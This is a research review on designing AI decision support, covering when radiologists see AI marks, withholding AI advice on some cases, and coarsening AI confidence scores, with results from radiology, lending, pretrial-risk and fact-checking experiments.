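The clearest difference is in reading time, though even that is uncertain. Singh and colleagues estimate that, compared with unaided reading, second reading adds 78 seconds per scan and concurrent reading saves 11. Neither figure is statistically significant, and the estimate for concurrent reading comes from only two studies. Two of the studies that Geppert and colleagues reviewed found larger savings from concurrent reading. The median time fell from 160 seconds to 86 in one, and the mean fell from 132 seconds to 98 in the other. Gleeson and colleagues cite several studies in which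 concurrent reading was faster than second reading and only minimally less accurate.

Similar savings appear when people make the marks. In a British lung screening trial, Nair and colleagues asked trained radiographers, who normally operate the scanners, to mark nodules for the radiologists. Radiologists who started from these marks found 91% of nodules, compared with 78% unaided, and took 7.2 minutes per scan instead of 9.1, not counting the radiographers' time. False alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. One of the four radiologists, who already found 89% of nodules unaided, gained almost nothing.

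Safety is still some reason to prefer second reading, because marks on the screen can stop doctors from looking elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had failed to mark the cancer. Eye tracking showed the radiologists looked at these images less thoroughly.

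A rough calculation shows why this danger may barely affect the total number of cancers found. Suppose an AI marks 85 of 100 cancers. If its marks lower the doctor's chance of finding each of the other 15 from 71% to 39%, concurrent reading loses about 5 cancers. Second reading would avoid that loss, but doctors who have already read the scan may dismiss more of the AI's correct marks. If they dismiss an extra 6%, the size of the gap Fogliato and colleagues found for flagged findings, they lose about 5 of the 85 marked cancers.

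### Judging breast lumps on ultrasound

Order seems to matter more when the AI comments on something the doctor has already seen. Barinov and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate 500 breast lumps on ultrasound, first unaided and then after seeing an AI's score. At least four weeks later, the radiologists rated 450 of the lumps with the AI's score shown from the start, along with 50 that had no score.

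The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless lump. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1. The AI alone scored 0.865.

| Condition | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.733 |
| AI's score shown after a first rating | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| AI's score shown from the start | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.799 |

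Seeing the AI's score from the start improved the ratings about twice as much, on average, as seeing it after a first rating. All three radiologists did significantly better than they had unaided when they saw the score from the start, but none did when they saw it later. Even with the score from the start, all three would have done better by adopting it as their own rating.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of order. Every radiologist did the answer-first session before the other one, so by the second session they had more practice and had already seen all the lumps. Some of the researchers also worked for Koios Medical, which makes the software. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a larger study of Koios software, with 15 doctors and 900 lumps, in which the average AUC rose only from 0.83 to 0.87.

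Still, Barinov and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for why order might matter here and not in lung screening. A doctor searching for nodules makes a list, and the AI's marks add to that list whether they appear early or late. Accepting a new mark means admitting an oversight, but it doesn't contradict anything the doctor has written down. But a doctor who has just rated a lump harmless has to reverse that judgement to follow the AI. The veterinary radiologists were in a similar position, since they had given a yes or no on all 33 findings before seeing any flags.

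### Marks from an AI and marks from a colleague

Two radiologists read each mammogram in many breast screening programmes, so some researchers have tested replacing one of them with an AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader's marks were on the screen from the start. In a random half of cases the marks came from an AI, and in the rest from one of five other radiologists. The researchers also decided at random whether to tell the second reader if the marks came from an AI or a radiologist.

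The AI's first readings were right for 74.0% of breasts, and the second readers raised this to 80.8%. The human first readings were right for 84.5%, and the second readers raised this only to 85.0%. The second readers helped mostly by removing false alarms. Over 1,760 readings, they cleared 193 of 394 false alarms and added 55. They also found 20 of 52 missed cancers but dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked correctly.

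Sossavi and colleagues also calculated that, after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. The AI's mistakes could have been easier to spot, so this may not mean that radiologists are warier of AI. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

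The random labelling is a better test of wariness. When second readers knew the marks came from an AI, they corrected its errors in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. The label takes almost no time to read, so it seems a better use of time than a second round of reading. But these readers had also seen a summary of how accurate the AI was and where it tended to fail, and a label may help less without one.

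All 13 correct marks that second readers dismissed came from the AI. The readers knew the source of seven marks but not of the other six, so distrust of AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the dismissals. Most of the cancers were small or subtle.

A large Swedish trial gives stronger reason to think that doctors discount an AI's findings. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a panel of radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* report the results:

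| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious in it, so the panel had some reason for doubt. The fairest comparison is between mammograms flagged by only the two radiologists and those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, since two of the three readers flagged the mammogram in each case. The panel recalled fewer women in the second group, even though cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled from that group as among those recalled from the first.

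The panel may still have chosen well. These figures don't show how many of the women it didn't recall had cancer, and the researchers plan to count the cancers found later. But if the panel had given the AI's assessment its proper weight, it would probably have recalled more of the women the AI flagged and fewer of those the AI didn't.

### What else differs between the two orders

Second reading gives the doctor another look at the scan as well as the AI's marks, and the second look might help by itself. When Barinov and colleagues' radiologists rated 50 lumps again without the AI, their new ratings matched their old ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because their ratings varied this much, averaging two unaided ratings would probably be more accurate than relying on one. To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers would need a group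 that reads every scan twice without AI, for the same total time, and none of the experiments above included one.

Many studies also include a much higher share of cancers than doctors normally see, which changes how they read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists flagged 34% of them in real screening. In a study where half of the cases were cancers, radiologists flagged 59% of them without AI and 46% with it. Being in the study therefore changed the share flagged more than having the AI did.

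Much of this distortion cancels out when researchers compare the two orders on the same artificial set of cases, but some may remain. A radiologist who expects to find a cancer in every other scan will probably search carefully even with the AI's marks on the screen. In real screening, where perhaps one scan in 200 shows a cancer, the marks might make the radiologist search less. Experiments could therefore understate the benefit of an unaided first look. They could also overstate it, if radiologists try harder on that first look in a study than they would at the end of a long shift.

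Geppert and colleagues judged all 11 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias. A much larger trial, with a planned 400,000 participants, began in October 2025, but it won't show whether radiologists should read a scan before or after seeing the AI's marks. According to *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists in the AI group will see the AI's report as soon as they open the mammogram, and the others will work without AI.

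### What a minute of second reading buys

In Hsu and colleagues' study of lung scans, readers found 82% of nodules with second reading and 80% with concurrent reading. There were about 2.3 nodules per scan, so second reading found about one extra nodule in every 22 scans. If second reading takes 89 seconds longer per scan, the gap between Singh and colleagues' two estimates, finding each extra nodule takes roughly 33 minutes of a radiologist's time. Most nodules are harmless, so finding an extra cancer would take far longer.

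Both inputs are uncertain. The two-point difference could easily be chance, in which case the extra reading time has no benefit. Readers found one extra nodule in roughly every three scans when they switched from unaided to concurrent reading, with no clear increase in reading time. Nearly all of the benefit comes from having the AI's marks, rather than from seeing them after an unaided read.

The trade-off is worse for judgements like those in the ultrasound and veterinary studies. Answering first took the veterinary radiologists no extra time, but it didn't make them more accurate, and it halved the share of X-rays on which they found the AI useful.

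Training is a better reason for second reading. Singh and colleagues warn that people who always see the marks first may lose the ability to find nodules themselves, or never develop it. They suggest concurrent reading for some of the work and second or unaided reading for the rest. This seems sensible for trainees, though none of the studies of reading order measured skill over time.

Hospitals can also keep the unaided first look without having every scan read again. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) describes a breast screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If they agreed not to recall the woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, another reader made the final decision. This found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with very few extra recalls. The AI's marks couldn't influence the first two readers,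 and extra reading time was spent only on cases where the AI disagreed with them. But the approach depends on the final reader taking the AI's flags seriously, which the Swedish panel may not have done.

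## Giving advice on some cases and not on others

The breast screening programme just described uses a form of selective advice, in which the system advises on some cases and not on others. The designer estimates for each case whether advice would improve the particular reviewer's decision, and withholds it if not. In the largest experiment so far, selective advice improved people's predictions slightly more than constant advice did, but the AI alone predicted better than people with either kind of advice.

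### When silence is better than advice

Suppose a loan officer handles 50 routine applications and 50 unusual ones. The AI is better at the routine ones, and the officer is better at the unusual ones. With advice on every case, the officer corrects some of their own mistakes but also gives up some right answers:

| Applications | Officer alone | AI alone | Officer with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% right | 90% right | 86% right |
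| Unusual | 90% right | 70% right | 80% right |
| All | 80% right | 80% right | 83% right |

If the system advises only on the routine applications, the officer is right on 86% of those and 90% of the others. Overall accuracy is 88%, 5 points higher than under full disclosure.

The designer has to compare the officer's decisions with and without advice, rather than comparing the officer with the AI. An AI weaker than the officer can still help if its disagreement makes the officer look again, and a stronger one doesn't help if the officer ignores it.

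The system must also recognise which kind each case is. If it puts a share s of each kind in the wrong group, accuracy falls to (88 − 13s)%. Advising on every case becomes the better choice once the system misplaces more than about 38% of cases. Choosing by coin toss would misplace half of them and give 81.5% accuracy, which is worse than advising on every case.

### Reluctance to contradict a recommendation

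The loan officer gives up right answers because the AI's advice changes their opinion. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe another way advice can do harm. In their model, the reviewer understands the evidence perfectly but treats the recommendation as a reference point, so a mistake made by going against it feels worse than the same mistake made with no recommendation.

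They give institutional and psychological reasons for this. A doctor who departs from a recommended procedure and harms a patient may face a malpractice suit, and a manager who hires a bad employee against the software's advice has more to explain. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and the recommended action gives them a baseline for judging losses.

Take a doctor who can order a precautionary test or send the patient home. Let C be the harm from an unnecessary test, M the harm from a missed illness, and F the extra dread of missing an illness after the AI has recommended a test. If p is the chance of illness, given everything the doctor knows, including the AI's advice, the doctor follows this rule:

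**Order the test if p > C / (C + M + F)**

With C = M = 1 and no dread, the doctor tests anyone whose chance of illness is above 50%. Dread of F = 2 lowers that threshold to 25%. A patient with a 30% chance of illness should go home, because the expected harm is 0.3 if they are sent home and 0.7 if they are tested. But with dread, the doctor perceives the expected harm of sending them home as 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and so orders the test.

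Reviewers often fear missing a real problem more than raising a false alarm. Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary test, and a judge who detains a harmless defendant never learns of the mistake. Reviewers are therefore more likely to follow a needless warning than a false reassurance.

Withholding some of the AI's scores can reduce this distortion. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the doctor and the AI each have an independent clue between 0 and 1, and the chance of illness is the average of the two. The AI turns its clue into a risk score between 25% and 75%. With F = 2, the doctor tests every patient who scores above 50%, whatever their own clue suggests. Suppose the system now withholds scores between about 40% and 60%, which covers 41% of patients, and the doctor feels no dread when there is no score. Working through the example gives these shares of right decisions:

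| Doctor | No AI | Score for every patient | Middle scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels no dread | 62.5% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Feels dread (F = 2) | 62.5% | 64.6% | 66.0% |

Withholding helps the second doctor because a score just above 50% contains almost no information, yet the doctor fears contradicting it as much as a higher score. Withholding slightly harms the first doctor, who would have used the information well. An organisation that removed the fear by changing how it assigns blame, as Lagziel and Tsodikovich recommend, could show every score and reach 66.7%.

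McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in the worst cases, any recommendation is worse than none. This happens when the reviewer knows much more than the AI but hardly ever dares to contradict it. They also point out that fear of contradicting the AI can be useful when reviewers take more risks than the organisation wants, because pressure to follow the AI may bring them closer to the organisation's goals.

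### Advising only where people make mistakes

To choose which cases to withhold advice on, a designer needs to know how people will react to an untried policy. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case result, an approach known as minimax. Under their rule, the system makes a recommendation only when it is confident that following it would improve on what the reviewer would decide alone.

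In a second paper, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, turn this idea into a procedure. For hiring, it works like this:

1. Collect decisions that managers made without the AI, and find out which applicants were good.
2. Group the applicants by the characteristics that the AI can see.
3. In each group, look at the applicants whom managers rejected. If hiring all of them would have been better, recommend hiring.
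4. Look at the applicants whom managers hired. If rejecting all of them would have been better, recommend rejection.
5. If neither is true, stay silent. If both are true, make the recommendation with the larger gain.

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the system recommends hiring if at least half of the rejected applicants in the group were good. This can't make decisions worse as long as managers are at least as willing to follow the recommendation when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and their decisions without a recommendation are no worse than before they had the AI.

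The threshold depends on how selectively managers follow the AI. If they are three times as likely to follow it when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, the system can recommend hiring once 25% of the rejected applicants were good. If they are only half as likely, the threshold rises to 67%. Estimating the share of good applicants among those rejected may be the hardest part in practice, since an employer rarely finds out how good they were.

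McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an experiment with 1,083 people recruited online, who each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw the job that each applicant wanted, and the AI saw only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. A chart showed everyone how jobs and types related to ability. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the type alone would be right 76% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five policies:

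| Policy | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Best guess, with silence | Reject | Silent | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Best guess for non-engineers | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Best guess for non-engineers, with silence | Reject | Silent | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

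Letting the AI stay silent on some cases, and otherwise give its ordinary best guess, raised accuracy by 2.6 points. The most successful policy gave advice on every case, though, and it did well because its designers had allowed for what people already knew. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so an AI working alone should hire all five. But two of the good ones were engineers, whom people would mostly hire whatever the AI recommended. Two of the other three were bad, so "reject" was the more useful advice for type E.

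Once the advice took account of this, withholding it on some cases brought no significant further gain (the bottom two rows of the table), even though it was better in theory. A perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with the last policy. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people do worse when a policy is too complicated.

The cautious rule would have chosen a different policy from any of these, in which the AI recommends hiring types B to E and gives no advice on type A. This result comes from applying the rule to the decisions of the group without AI and assuming that people are equally likely to follow the AI whether they are right or wrong. People who followed every recommendation would be right about 78% of the time. That is well above 69.5%, but a designer who knew more about how people would respond could do better.

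### A system that learned when to advise

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that took account of each person's own answer. They asked 1,096 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict how likely criminal defendants released before trial were to commit another crime or miss a court date. Each person judged 50 real past cases, choosing a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

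One algorithm estimated the risk and another decided whether to show that estimate. The researchers trained the second algorithm on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help in an earlier experiment. They labelled each prediction "advise" if the risk estimate had been more accurate than the person, and "don't advise" otherwise. The second algorithm learned to predict the label from the defendant's description, the risk estimate and the person's own prediction. In the new experiment, it made the right choice 74.1% of the time and gave advice on 37% of predictions.

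Everyone therefore had to answer first. They could revise their prediction if the system gave advice; otherwise their first prediction stood. Noti and Chen compared this with no advice, advice on every case, advice on random cases, and advice from an "omniscient" system that knew what each defendant had gone on to do. The main score is 1 minus the square of the error, so someone who gave a 30% risk to a defendant who broke the terms would score 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

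| When the AI advised | Average score | Advice accepted | First prediction at least as accurate as the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.5% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 58.0% |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 68.3% | 56.8% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| Whenever the AI was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% | 60.6% |

People given selective advice scored significantly higher than people given constant advice, but the AI alone scored about 0.80. Answering 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.79, if these defendants broke the terms as often as those in the full dataset. On a simpler score, 1 minus the error, people given selective advice did beat the AI, by 0.62 to about 0.60. But that score favors extreme answers so heavily that answering 0% every time would score about 0.70.

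With selective advice, people wrongly judged fewer law-abiding defendants to be risks (22.9%, against 38.0% with constant advice) but missed more of those who broke the terms (51.4%, against 41.8%). Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against further crime.

The last column of the table measures effort, or at least accuracy without help. People who knew that advice might follow made better first predictions than people who never got any. Noti and Chen see this as evidence that people learned from the advice, especially when it was selective. If expecting advice also made people try less hard, the effect must have been smaller than the benefit of learning. However, participants had only a short description of each defendant, so they had little extra work to skip.

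### Why not let the AI decide those cases?

In the loan example, the officer with advice is right on 86% of the routine applications, while the AI alone is right on 90%. If the AI decided those and the officer decided the rest, overall accuracy would be 90% instead of 88%. Whenever advice moves a reviewer only part of the way from their own accuracy towards the AI's, either the reviewer or the AI alone is more accurate than the reviewer with advice. Selective advice beats dividing the cases between them only where the reviewer and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

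Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information such as the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came partly from the same image.

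The researchers then used the experimental data to calculate how best to divide the work between radiologists and AI. They found that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and very few to a radiologist with AI advice. They did not test this arrangement in a trial. The later fact-checking study, by some of the same researchers, also supported automating the cases where the AI was confident.

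The hiring experiment is a counterexample. Under the best policy, 81.6% of decisions were right, while the best possible AI working alone would have got 76% right. But the designers gave people information that the AI lacked and a chart explaining exactly how to use it. Reviewers who see mostly the same evidence as the AI have less to add.

### Rarer advice can be more persuasive

People may also tire of constant advice. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people accepted 30.5% of the advice when it came every time and 68.3% when it came at random. The random advice was no better chosen, so people may have accepted more of it simply because it came less often.

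Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. The analysis covers 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each question had four or five options, two of which were equally good. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they were right.

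One group got advice on every question. The other group was told beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its input would help. In fact, the AI gave no advice on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups then got the same advice on the last two questions, where the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The AI's advice was always correct.

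The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Wolczynski and colleagues classed the 115 people with the highest self-ratings as experts:

| Group | Result | Constant advice | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Accepted the advice on the last two questions | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Self-rated experts | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else | Accepted the advice on the last two questions | 73.4% | 68.1% |
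| Everyone else | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The two groups' responses differed significantly, but the fall in acceptance among non-experts was not significant by itself. People's confidence, not their actual accuracy, predicted how they responded to selective advice.

Withholding advice on some cases seems to have kept the experts receptive, not made them keener than they were at the start. Where their first answer was wrong, experts with constant advice accepted 56.7% of the AI's corrections at first and 41.4% later. With selective advice, the rate went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental work of repeatedly weighing the AI's opinion against one's own, but they estimate that reducing this work accounts for only 2.3 points of the increase in acceptance.

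The experts may also have been reacting to pointless advice. Where one group got no advice, the constant-advice group got two recommendations to pick a particular good option, even if they had already picked the other good one. The researchers found no sign that frequent disagreement had put people off, but with only 55 experts in the constant-advice group, they could easily have missed such an effect.

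The benefit for accuracy is less clear. During the phase with random silences, people with selective advice gave the right final answer 83% of the time, compared with 91% for those with constant advice. On the last two questions, the two groups were right 86% and 87% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, selective advice improved the final answers of self-rated experts relative to everyone else's. A real system would stay silent when its advice was likely to be poor, so it should lose less accuracy than one that withholds good advice at random.

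In this experiment, withholding advice made confident people follow the AI more often afterwards, which complicates the idea of using it to make reviewers more independent. The change was useful because the AI was always right. With an AI that sometimes errs, the same receptiveness could increase overreliance, but this experiment couldn't measure that.

### What reviewers can infer from silence

A reviewer who knows the policy for giving advice can learn from its absence. In the hiring experiment, no advice meant that the applicant was type B or C. All the sales applicants of those types were good and all the communications applicants were bad, so the absence of advice was as informative as a recommendation. Many participants evidently missed this, since their results fell far short of what was possible.

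Noti and Chen's system decided whether to give advice after seeing the person's own answer, so getting no advice was a weak sign that the answer was good. The reported figures imply that people were at least as accurate as the AI in about 79% of the cases where it gave no advice, compared with 62.5% of all cases. A reviewer who noticed this could reasonably become more confident each time the system gave no advice. But in about a fifth of those cases the reviewer would still be less accurate than the AI, and nothing would alert them.

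Withholding a score can also cause the fear it is meant to remove, if the doctor can infer roughly what the score was. In the doctor example, the system withholds scores on both sides of 50%, so the doctor takes silence to mean an even chance of illness. If it withheld only scores between 50% and 70%, a doctor who knew this would take silence to mean a chance of about 60%, and might be as reluctant to send the patient home as if they had seen the score. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore treat a withheld score as a vaguer score rather than as no score.

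A more dangerous mistake is to assume that when the AI gives no advice, it has examined the case and found nothing wrong. The radiologists who missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them may have made this mistake. The screen should therefore show whether the AI was unsure or found nothing, because a case it was unsure about needs a closer look, while finding nothing may justify a quicker one.

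Reviewers who expect advice may work less carefully, so it also matters when they learn that they won't get any. With Noti and Chen's system, people found out only after they had answered. A system that tells reviewers in advance avoids this problem, but it can't use their answer to decide whether to advise them, so it has to predict from the case alone whether they will need help.

Giving advice on only some cases depends on reviewers understanding the policy. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their instructions on 360 people before the experiment began, and they warn that users may mistake unexplained silence for a malfunction. In the hiring experiment, 376 of the 961 people who worked with an AI answered at least one question about its policy incorrectly, even though the explanation was in front of them. McLaughlin and Spiess found that the differences between policies were clearer among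 people who had answered every question correctly, and mostly not significant among the others.

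## Showing a coarser version of the AI's confidence

Withholding a score has the effect of making it vaguer, and coarsening does this in every case without showing the reviewer anything false. The designer sorts the AI's confidence scores into a few categories and shows the reviewer only the category, such as "above 50%" instead of 63%.

Many organisations already do this. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) mentions a 1-to-6 risk score for American defendants awaiting trial, and dental software that shows the risk of disease in three coloured bands. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, provide software that sorts applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". Designers often choose such categories by rule of thumb.

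Two experiments have tested more carefully chosen ways to coarsen the AI's confidence. Loan specialists made better decisions with a yes-or-no signal that had a well-placed cutoff than with the AI's exact score, while fact-checkers did as well with three confidence levels as with exact scores. Neither group worked harder when the advice was coarser, and in both experiments letting the AI decide some or all of the cases gave better results.

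### How less information can help

Coarsening the AI's confidence score can help only reviewers who use the extra detail badly, because a reviewer who weighs evidence perfectly could always ignore that detail.

Suppose a loan officer has 100 applications. The AI correctly gives 40 of them a 60% chance of repayment and the other 60 a 90% chance. The officer has no information that the AI lacks, so their best option is to approve everyone, which is the right decision 78 times. But the officer guesses that any given applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, and averages this guess with the AI's score.

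- With exact scores, the officer turns 60% into 47.5% and rejects those applicants, which is right for 16 of the 40. They turn 90% into 62.5% and approve those applicants, which is right for 54 of the 60. The total is 70.
- With the message "above 50%", the officer knows only that 78% of such applicants repay. They turn this into 56.5%, approve all 100 and are right 78 times.

The coarser message works by grouping cases the officer would get wrong with cases they would get right, so its effect depends on where the designer draws the line. A line at 70% would leave the 60% applicants in their own category, and the officer would reject them as before. A line at 30% could put applicants with a 40% chance in the same category as the good ones, and the officer would approve them too.

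Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows what evidence a biased reviewer has on a case, some yes-or-no signal always works better than the exact score. Designers rarely know this. When they don't, the best cutoff for the signal is roughly the point where someone who saw only the AI's score would switch from rejecting to approving, which is 50% when wrongly approving is as bad as wrongly rejecting. This result holds only if small shifts in the cutoff barely change who follows the signal, and if the people who follow it have much the same evidence as everyone else. Even with that cutoff, whether the signal works better than the exact score depends on the reviewers.

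Coarsening does harm when the reviewer has useful evidence of their own. Suppose the AI gives one applicant a 60% chance of repaying and another 90%, and the officer phones their former employers and gets a bad reference for each. If a bad reference is three times as likely for someone who will default as for someone who will repay, the chances should fall to 33% and 75%. An officer who reasons well and sees the exact scores will reject the first applicant and approve the second. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the same officer will estimate a 54% chance for both and approve both, although two thirds of applicants like the first one will default.

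*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) proves that coarsening can completely undo the effects of biased reasoning only if the categories meet two conditions. Each category must lead the person to the right decision despite their bias, and together the categories must preserve all the original information that matters for the decision. "Above 50%" meets both conditions for the gloomy officer but fails the second once references come in. Braghieri also finds that biased reasoning is hardest to correct this way in decisions where good information is most valuable.

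### Loan specialists with a yes or a no

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. For each application they saw the size of the loan, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. Approving every application would have been correct 66% of the time.

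The AI had learned from about 300,000 past applications and had access to everything the specialists saw. Once its score was known, the specialists' own opinions did nothing to improve the prediction. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order:

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact score | 69.8% |
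| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The signal with a 50% threshold beat the exact score by 4 points and no AI by 6. The exact score was not significantly better than no AI. The signals with thresholds of 30% and 70% did about as badly as no AI, so a poorly chosen threshold can eliminate the whole benefit.

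Most of the improvement came on applications with middling scores, as in the example of the gloomy officer. When the AI's score was between 34% and 66%, specialists were right 66% of the time with the signal at 50% and 58% of the time with the exact score. Without AI, they were right 61% of the time, so the exact score made them less accurate. Overall, wrong rejections fell from 15.2% of decisions with the exact score to 11.7% with the signal, and wrong approvals fell from 14.9% to 13.3%.

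The specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the signal, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the exact score, so spending more time does not explain their better results. More likely, the signal led them to give the AI's opinion more of the weight it deserved.

A separate quiz supports this. It asked participants how far they would trust a fault report from an AI and from an equally accurate human inspector. The 36 specialists who leaned most towards the AI did equally well with the exact score and the signal, at about 74%. The other 113 did better with the signal (75.3%) than with the exact score (68.5%). Coarsening seems to have helped only the people who were discounting the AI.

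The result is less secure than it first appears. The 4-point advantage over the exact score shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications the specialists were given. Among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, about two thirds of the total, the adjusted advantage is 1.8 points and not statistically significant. The reported margins of error may also be too small, because they are about what one would get by treating all 7,450 decisions as independent, although each specialist made 50 of them.

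Specialists also differed in what suited them. Men improved by 9.5 points and women by 2.6 when they went from no AI to the signal with a 50% cutoff. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cutoff for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points. The AEA RCT Registry (2025) lists a follow-up experiment with 200 to 300 loan officers that compares personal cutoffs with a single one.

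When the researchers let specialists choose their help at the end, 69 chose the exact score, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI. Those who wanted a signal could set its threshold, and many set it above 50%, where it would have helped them less.

The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists who saw its exact score were less accurate, and the signal at 50% closed about a third of that gap. Since the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, they would have done even better by approving every "yes" and rejecting every "no". Dreyfuss and Hoong intend coarsening for organisations that have to keep a person in charge, as many lenders do because they are legally liable for their decisions.

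### Calculating whether to blur a score

There are endless ways to divide up a score, and testing them one at a time would take far too long. Agarwal and colleagues developed a shortcut for yes-or-no questions. The designer shows reviewers the AI's exact scores and measures a single curve:

**V(x) = the chance that a reviewer decides correctly when shown an AI probability of x**

The scores have to be calibrated, as GPT-4o's were. The curve already includes the reviewers' biases, what they find out for themselves, and any drop in effort when they see a confident score, so the designer doesn't need to know how much each contributes.

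Suppose an AI gives half of all statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. Reviewers are right 60% of the time when they see 50% (V(0.5) = 0.60) and 80% of the time when they see 90% (V(0.9) = 0.80). When they see the exact scores, they are right on 70% of statements overall.

If the designer pools the two groups, every statement carries the average score of 70%. If V(0.7) = 0.68, reviewers are right 68% of the time, so pooling lowers their accuracy by 2 points. If V(0.7) were 0.73, pooling would raise it by 3 points.

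In general, exact scores are best whenever V is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Chen and colleagues applied this test to a theoretical doctor, but here the designer can measure V from real decisions.

A strong enough drop in effort would bend the curve the other way. Suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time when they check a statement. They check when they see 50% or 70%, but at 90% they accept the AI's answer and are right 90% of the time. If exact scores of 50% and 90% are equally common, the reviewers' accuracy averages 92.5%. If the designer shows 70% for everything, they check everything and reach 95%. Theorists who argue for hiding an AI's precision to preserve effort have this case in mind.

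The same curve also shows which cases to automate. An AI working alone on a statement with score x is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. In the first example, it would get 50% of the uncertain statements and 90% of the confident ones right, or 70% overall. If it decides only the confident statements and reviewers decide the rest, accuracy is (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 75%, which is 5 points better than full automation or full disclosure.

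### Five policies for fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues measured V in the first stage of their fact-checking experiment, in July 2024. They showed GPT-4o's exact scores to 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements. The curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). At a score of 50%, where the AI alone could only guess, participants were right 62% of the time. Based on this curve, the best policy is to have people judge the statements with scores between 33% and 69% and let the AI decide the rest.

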